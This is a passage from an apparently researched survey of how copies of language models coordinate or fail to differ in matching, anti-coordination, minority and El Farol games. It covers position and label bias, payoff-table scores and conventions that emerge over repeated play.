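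*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* rotated the labels of the actions and converted the answers back before scoring them. It defined a game's label bias as the spread of its score across rotations. The rotation was meant to stop a model that favors the first option from appearing to coordinate. This works only if the two copies of the model see different rotations, and the paper does not specify whether they did. If both saw the same rotation, two copies that always took the first action would match every time. As long as all matches paid the same, their score would never change, and the measured label bias would be zero even though they chose only by position. The measure works better in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where taking the first action means cooperating in one rotation and defecting in another.

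Ballestero and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by asking open-ended questions. The problem may return in their follow-up test, where each model wrote a list of answers and then chose one at random. The models probably listed the months from January to December in most runs, so a habit of choosing the seventh item would look like a preference for July. Shuffling the list before the model chose from it would distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a month.

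*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of repeated games, always called the actions A and B and listed A first. It lists the effect of this choice as an open question.

| Study | Treatment of order | Did both players see the same order? |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Three random orders per question | In about a third of pairs, if pooled |
| *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* | Rotated action labels | Not stated |
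| Ballestero and colleagues | No list in the main experiment | Does not apply |
| *Do Language Models Mix?* | Each action first equally often | Yes, both players' options changed together |
| Wang | New letters and order for every query | No |
| *Cheap Talk* | A always before B | Yes |

### How strong is position bias in recent models?

Position bias on exam questions is now small in the best models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of four positions and measured how much accuracy changed. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step cut its gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. The researchers call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune", though they found larger gaps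 in other languages, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

When models choose between two candidates, the effect of order varies by model. *PerSo* (2026) asked models to choose between two persuaders. Of the 15 models, 12 chose the first one between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favored the second. Order had a much stronger effect on older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed 27 runs in which models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between two texts. They chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and order decided 40% of the comparisons in the median run.

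These tests understate the problem for matching and differing games, because the options in the tests differ in quality and a model that can detect the difference can choose by quality instead of position. In a matching game, every answer has the same payoff, so the payoffs give no basis for choosing one over another. An early study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, which *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews, suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between its top choices.

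The results from *Do Language Models Mix?* fit this explanation. With reasoning on, listing order mattered mainly where the prizes left the model indifferent, and there it determined nearly every choice. The open models Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 chose the first-listed action in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Reasoning may reduce position bias on exams because it leads to the correct answer, but in a game without a correct answer, a model can reason and still choose the first option. Good exam results are therefore not reliable evidence that order won't matter in a matching game.

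### Letters and numbers

Lists often attach a letter or number to each option, and a model may favor an option's label rather than its position. Researchers have disagreed about which matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a 2024 paper that attributed more of the bias to the letters. It also cites a study that found a preference for "A" across 43 models even after shuffling the options.

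Recent game experiments confirm that the letters used to label actions affect models' choices. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss consistently preferred particular action letters, which partly explained why they missed the action with the best payoff. Avoiding A and B does not solve the problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* used the pairs J and F, K and Q, and W and Z. When the models had to answer immediately, Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J rather than F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z rather than W.

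Other results suggest that position matters. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models selecting from up to 160 numbered candidates mostly chose ones near the front, and similar patterns persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, Llama models tended to make A the correct answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to choose B. Without letters, models put the correct answer first more often, so letters seem to weaken the preference for first place in that task. Models may behave differently when answering questions than when writing them.

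Numbers can influence a choice even when they label the players instead of the options. Ezaki and colleagues numbered the four members of a group from 1 to 4 and asked each whether to participate in a task, with a target participation rate of one-third. Copies of GPT-6 Sol participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, depending on their number.

A researcher has to vary labels and positions independently to tell their effects apart. If A always comes first, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for first place. If the researcher shuffles the order but always labels Paris "A", a preference for A looks like a preference for Paris. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) avoided both problems by drawing a random pair of letters for each trial and a random order for each round. In a matching game, the researcher must also score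 matches by item rather than by letter, since two players who answer "B" may mean different cities.

### An error or a focal point?

Players in a matching game need something to tell the options apart. Ballestero and colleagues assume, as is standard in this research, that both players see the same labels and know that they do. A shared order could serve the same purpose as shared labels, so an effect of order is not necessarily an error to remove by shuffling. People use a similar cue in open-ended games, where many choose A, the first letter of the alphabet.

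According to Aharon and colleagues, models often wrote that they chose the first option because another language model would probably do the same. This reasoning is secondary salience, and it would lead copies to match if they saw the options in the same order. Deployed copies may well do so, for example when they read the same database table or form.

The argument's weakness is that the models did not know whether their partners saw the options in the same order. Aharon and colleagues' prompt mentioned a partner but not the partner's order, and most pairs of runs had different orders. A model that assumes a shared order wrongly treats what it sees as what everybody sees. Choosing by position also fails without warning if one firm sorts its list by price and another sorts it alphabetically.

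A habit of choosing the first option can also be mistaken for coordination. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* took the first action even in a game where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so choosing it could not help them coordinate. A model that chooses the first option 70% of the time, whether it is just picking an option, trying to match or trying to differ, is not using order to coordinate. It probably is if the rate rises to 90% when matching is rewarded and drops to 30% when differing is rewarded.

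Order is therefore a legitimate focal point when the players know that they share it. Without that knowledge, a match on the first option shows only that the researcher gave both players the same list, so counting it as evidence of coordination would be misleading. But excluding such matches entirely would also hide how copies behave when they do share a list, and that behavior causes collisions in the differing game.

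### Measuring the effect of order

It is best to measure and report agreement both when all players see the options in the same order and when each player's order is drawn independently. Ezaki and colleagues made a similar comparison with identifiers. When all four members of a group received the same random identifier, the average participation rate of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed about the same, so it did not reveal that all four members made the same choice in 91% and 88% of groups, respectively. If the members had chosen independently, the expected figures would have been 19% and 22%.

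For a list of n options, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a set of orders that puts every option in every position equally often. Rotating the list one place at a time gives n such orders.
2. Run each order the same number of times in the picking, matching and differing arms, and vary any letters or numbers separately.
3. Calculate agreement within each order and average the results. This is the shared-order rate.
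4. Calculate agreement between runs from different orders. With m orders, the independent-order rate is 1/m times the shared-order rate plus (m − 1)/m times this between-order rate.
5. Report the difference between the shared-order and independent-order rates for each arm.

Both calculations use the same runs, so the comparison needs no extra ones. The share of above-chance agreement that comes from order is the difference divided by (shared-order rate − 1/n). The table shows this calculation for three imaginary models choosing among four options.

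| How the model chooses | Shared order | Independent orders | Share due to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option 70% of the time, each other 10% | 52% | 25% | All |
| First option half the time, Paris half the time | 63% | 44% | Half |
| Always Paris | 100% | 100% | None |

A second experiment could test whether models use order deliberately. Half of the runs would include the sentence "the other player sees these options in the same order", and the other half would include "the other player sees these options in a separately shuffled order". If models choose the first option more often when matching pays and they are told the order is shared, they are treating order as a focal point. If the rate stays the same, their tendency to choose the first option doesn't depend on what the other player sees.

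## Do the findings hold with payoff tables, larger groups and repeated rounds?

In the twelve-topic experiment, each player answered once, wanted the same outcome as its partner and never learned what the partner had said. In many real tasks, two firms' agents may prefer different outcomes, dozens of agents may compete for one resource, or agents may meet repeatedly and react to earlier rounds. In games with these features, copies of a model mostly still find matching easier than differing. But two strong models seem to differ more reliably than identical players can, and copies sometimes fail at matching too.

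### Payoff tables

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, a study from August 2026, gave payoff tables to thirteen models and told each model that the other player was running the same model. Two were commercial, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The tables had two to ten actions. The study covered about 53,000 games, including some team games.

Each model wrote a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two players' probabilities. To choose evenly among ten actions, a model only has to write 0.1 ten times. When it answers a single question, by contrast, it has to make the random choice itself, which models do badly.

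#### How the score works

The score compares the players' joint payoff, a, with three reference payoffs. N is the joint payoff at a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same probabilities (the worst one, if there are several). O and W are the best and worst joint payoffs in the table.

$$s = \frac{a-N}{O-N} \text{ if } a \ge N, \qquad s = \frac{a-N}{N-W} \text{ if } a < N$$

A score of 0 therefore means the players did as well as they would at equilibrium, +1 means the best possible outcome, and −1 means the worst.

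Suppose each player earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, there are k actions, and the players' agreement rate is A. In a matching game, players who agree more often than chance score (kA − 1)/(k − 1). In a differing game, where N is the payoff from uniform random choice, players who match less than 1/k of the time score 1 − kA, and those who match more often score −(kA − 1)/(k − 1). Two players who choose each action with the same probabilities match at least 1/k of the time, so with these payoffs they can't score above zero in a differing game.

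#### The results

Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored above zero when the payoff rewarded matching but below −0.5 when it rewarded differing. With the simple payoffs above, −0.5 corresponds to an agreement rate of 75% with two actions and 55% with ten. The models must have put most of the probability on the same action. Bad random sampling can't explain the low scores, because the models only had to write probabilities down.

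The commercial models did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the differing game. With two actions and simple payoffs, that score would mean its copies matched at most 7% of the time, far below the 50% minimum for identical players.

#### How could copies beat the limit?

Something probably distinguished the two copies. The researchers say they queried them "as Players 1 and 2". If each prompt named its player, both copies could reason that Player 1 should take the first action and Player 2 the second. But the researchers also attribute the open models' failures to the lack of a "player index". They print neither the prompts nor the payoffs for the differing game, so readers can't tell which description is right.

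Unequal payoffs could also separate the copies. If one player gets a higher payoff from the first action and the other from the second, each can choose the action with its own higher payoff, and their choices will differ. Rotating the action labels could also have separated the copies, if each was given a different rotation.

A rerun could rule out all three explanations by giving both copies the same prompt, with the same order of actions and payoffs that don't depend on which player is which. If the commercial models still scored well above zero in a simple differing game, some unnoticed asymmetry would have to remain. For now, their scores suggest that they can use a difference between players when there is one. If the open models saw the same player names, they failed to use them, much as Yuan and colleagues' copies failed to use the labels "Leader" and "Follower".

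The models know that they face a copy in every condition of the study, so it can't show whether knowing this helped. Hayler and colleagues found that it hurt in the game with the cat and the dog. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, took the safe option of removing the wall in about 75% of cases. When they told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5% and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw.

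#### When the players want different things

Payoff tables can also include conflicting interests, unlike questions such as "name any city". In the game battle of the sexes, both players want to match but prefer to match on different actions. In the study's example, a match on one action gives the players 3 and 2, and a match on the other presumably gives them 2 and 3.

Copies can fail here because they reason the same way. If each picks its own favorite, their actions differ and they earn nothing. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the open models, scored −0.88, which, with the example's payoffs, would mean its copies matched only about 6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, well below its result in the pure matching game. The copies' advantage at matching therefore depends on both having the same position in the game.

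### Teams and larger groups

The same study put the eleven open models in games between two teams, each with two or three copies. Only the number of players choosing each action affected the payoffs. The researchers left out the commercial models because of the cost.

In one game, both teams earned more when they split their choices between the actions in similar proportions. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored highest, at only 0.13, and most models scored below zero. In a congestion game, where both teams lose when too many players use one resource, those two models scored about 0.5, and most of the others again scored below zero. With three actions, nearly all scores were below zero in both games.

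The two best models did better at avoiding congestion than at matching proportions, so these results don't show the usual contrast. But matching another team's proportions differs from giving the same answer, because a team has to predict how several players will divide themselves. The researchers suggest that this gets harder with more actions, since each one adds possible divisions. They also played each team game only eight or nine times.

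#### Group Binary Search

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares models with people in groups of 2 to 17. The groups play Group Binary Search, in which every player submits a number and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. They never see one another's numbers. A game lasts up to 15 rounds, and each group plays ten games in a row.

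If three players' numbers add up to 30 more than the target, they can win by each lowering their number by 10, or by one player lowering theirs by 30 while the other two keep theirs. If each player tries to correct the whole error, the sum falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low, so identical reactions can make the error worse. The game therefore measures whether players can divide a correction among themselves.

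The table shows the average number of rounds a group needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The human results come from an experiment published in 2011. Both models wrote out their reasoning.

| Group size | Feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Size of error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 2–3 | Direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 4–7 | Size of error | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
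| 4–7 | Direction only | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 10–17 | Size of error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 10–17 | Direction only | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

People finished sooner when they knew the size of the error, but Llama 3.3 took longer, apparently because every copy corrected too much. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139%. At those rates, a group of people that was 100 too high would still be 23 too high after one round, and a group of models would be 39 too low.

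People also settled into different roles. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which left fewer players to make corrections. None of the models' players did this. Human groups improved over the ten games, while most models' results stayed flat and some got worse.

Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 needed about as many rounds as people in most conditions, so similar reactions don't always prevent a group from succeeding. The four models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adjust more carefully. Training can also change this behavior. A Qwen model kept its number and gave a coherent reason more often when Maini and colleagues rewarded it for doing so.

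### Winning by being in the minority

Repeated play gives copies more than one chance to differ. Suppose two copies each choose between two actions at random, choose again at random after every collision, and keep their actions once they differ. They collide half the time in the first round, but the chance that they are still colliding in the tenth is about 1 in 1,000. They need no names or messages, because their different actions give them different histories. Repeated differing games therefore measure whether models can use history in this way.

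In November 2026, Chong, Khor and Ismady used the minority game in *Crowded at the Frontier* to test what happens to a stronger model's advantage as more players use it. In this game, an odd number of players each choose side A or side B. Everyone on the less crowded side wins a point, and everyone else loses one. The researchers mixed players running the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with players running a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

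#### Herding or sharing

Suppose each weaker player chooses A 60% of the time. Each stronger player notices this and chooses B 80% of the time.

| Players out of 100 | Expected on A | Expected on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stronger, 80 weaker | 52 | 48 | B wins, so most stronger players win |
| 25 stronger, 75 weaker | 50 | 50 | The sides balance |
| 30 stronger, 70 weaker | 48 | 52 | A wins, so most stronger players lose |

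In general, if weaker players choose A with probability 1/2 + ε and stronger players choose B with probability q, the sides balance when the stronger players' share is

$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}$$

Below this share, the stronger model has an advantage. Chong and colleagues derive two predictions for what happens above it. One is that if the stronger players herd, they all keep following the same rule, crowd side B and do worse than the weaker players.

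If the stronger players share, only as many of them choose side B as can do so while keeping it the minority. With 30 stronger players out of 100, about 22 would choose B and 8 would choose A. The stronger players would then gain about 0.47 points per round on average, while the weaker players would lose 0.2. The game doesn't determine which eight should lose, so the stronger players would have to take turns or randomize.

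#### The eleven-player pilot

Each run of the pilot had eleven players and 100 rounds, and the researchers analyzed the last 50 rounds. Players saw the last three winning sides and their own recent results, but not which models the other players were running. The table shows the stronger model's average points per round minus the weaker model's.

| Stronger players | Share | Measured advantage | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction |
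|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

With two or more stronger players, the results are much closer to herding. At a share of 0.55, the stronger model did clearly worse than the weaker one. When all eleven players used the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points per round. If they had ignored the history and flipped coins, each would have lost only about 0.25.

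The reversal could have happened without the stronger model working out what the weaker players would do, because six players out of eleven are a majority on their own and any rule they share tends to put them on the crowded side. Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared rule unrelated to the weaker players' choices would give −0.28, almost the same as herding. Only the result for a single stronger player separates the two explanations, and it has a standard error of 0.13. The whole pilot used one pair of models and at most three runs per condition.

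#### Why private random numbers did not help

In another condition, each player received a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. At a share of 0.55, the correlation between the stronger players' choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still did worse than the weaker players, by 0.24 points in a single run. The lone stronger player also lost its advantage.

Players on the crowded side need to randomize more as their share grows. With the pilot's estimates, Chong and colleagues' formula for large populations implies that stronger players with a share of 0.55 would have to replace about 86% of their choices with coin flips to stop crowding themselves out. Only about a sixth of their choices appear to have followed the random number. A lone stronger player has nobody to collide with, so randomizing only wastes whatever it has learned about the others.

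As in Wang's experiments with a die, access to randomness was not enough. The pilot also supports the finding that copies are bad at differing, and shows that a shared history doesn't necessarily fix this. The minority game has no version that rewards matching, so it can't test how well copies match.

### Crowded bars

The minority game grew out of the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overcrowded it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four players who each flipped a coin would overcrowd it 31.25% of the time.

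Coin flipping is a harsh benchmark because the payoffs reward going more than half the time. A player who goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, while a player who stays away wins only if all three go. In the equilibrium where all players go with the same probability, each goes about 65% of the time, and the resource is overcrowded 57% of the time. The smaller models therefore overcrowded the resource about as often as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

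Mori and Johnson acknowledge that even that difference may not come from model size, because the runs also varied in other ways. Personality prompts alone had a large effect. In groups of three sharing a resource with room for one, agents told to be cautious overcrowded it in 25% of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, gave twenty copies of GPT-4o different starting places on a grid and separate memories, and let them exchange messages with neighbors. Over ten runs, the number of copies in the bar usually settled slightly above the crowding threshold of twelve. One copy repeatedly left to make room for others. Identical models can therefore spread out when their circumstances differ, but this was not a strict test of whether they diverge when rewarded for it, because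 the prompt set no goal and offered no reward.

None of these studies tested people alongside the models. Mori and Johnson cite an experiment in which human attendance also swung widely and rarely reached equilibrium. But *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) takes its design from a routing experiment in which 18 people learned, over 40 rounds, to spread out across roads as theory predicts. People are clearly better than models at differing on single questions, but they may not be better in every repeated game.

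#### Seeing what others did

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested both kinds of game with ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The copies played for 20 rounds, and the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see.

Seeing more of what others did tended to help in a game where the group had to reach a target sum. It made little difference in a game where everyone had to cooperate, because the copies already did so. In the El Farol game, it made the group do worse, because the copies tried to avoid what they had seen others do, and many copies avoiding the same crowd at once form a new one.

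The same information helped copies coordinate but hurt them when they had to spread out. This is some of the most direct evidence that the contrast extends to repeated play, though it comes from one small model, and results did not change steadily as the copies saw more of it.

### Taking turns

Two players who prefer different answers can share the benefits by alternating between the answers, as people often do in repeated games. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of battle of the sexes against a program that alternated. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, even though it correctly predicted the program's alternation from round 5 when the researchers asked it to predict the moves. When they asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 6.

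The results vary by model. In the repeated battle of the sexes in *FAIRGAME*, Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated at the end, while Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly. A single question about cities could not reveal this difference, because the players' interests don't conflict and they play only one round.

Copies may also alternate between actions in step with each other, so their choices never differ. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, copies played ten rounds of Snowdrift, another name for chicken, in which the best reply to either action is the other one. Without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 games. In 88% of those games, the two copies made the same choice as each other in every round. For Granite 3.3 8B, the figure was 80%.

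Each copy earns 3 points when both choose A and nothing when both choose B, so switching together averages 1.5 points per round. If one copy had started with the opposite action, each would have alternated between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, twice as much. Either copy could have broken the pattern by repeating its action once, and both had the history they needed to do so, but they reacted to it in the same way.

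Letting the copies exchange a short message before each round reduced switching in Snowdrift by about 52 percentage points. Across the study's four games, messages mainly led both copies to keep choosing A, the cooperative action, rather than take turns at different actions.

A single coordination rate doesn't show whether a model does equally well when it has to match and when it has to differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models. These rates suggest that the models are similar, but they could hide differences in how well each model does on the two tasks.

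### Conventions that form through play

History is much more useful for matching. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language model copies from a group of 24. Both players chose from the same ten letters and gained points if they matched. Each player had a record of only its own last five games and no information that a larger group existed.

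At first, copies with no favorite letter would match only about 10% of the time. But a letter that happened to produce a few early matches became more attractive, and soon all the copies used it. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed. The researchers shuffled the list for each player in each round, so the copies could not have agreed by choosing the first letter listed.

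This shows that copies can learn to match without starting from a shared habit, which a single question can't test. It also shows why experience affects play so differently in the two games. A chance success in a matching game gives all the players the same answer to copy, but in a differing game it helps only if they respond by keeping different answers.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about this game, known as the naming game, and be reproducing its familiar result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the copies had to adapt to the choices they met during play. A model could learn from reading about the game to repeat whatever has worked, but not which letter its group will adopt. The objection therefore weakens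 the claim that models invented this strategy more than the claim that they used their history.

A group's convention can also differ from what its members first prefer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model chooses each of two words after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

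Large enough groups of copies of one model settled on the same word every time they reached agreement. The size needed ranged from two copies to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Different models could reach opposite conventions, so two groups could each agree internally and still fail to match each other. Groups of Qwen and Phi copies settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies settled on "his", although single copies of all four models had nearly identical preferences.
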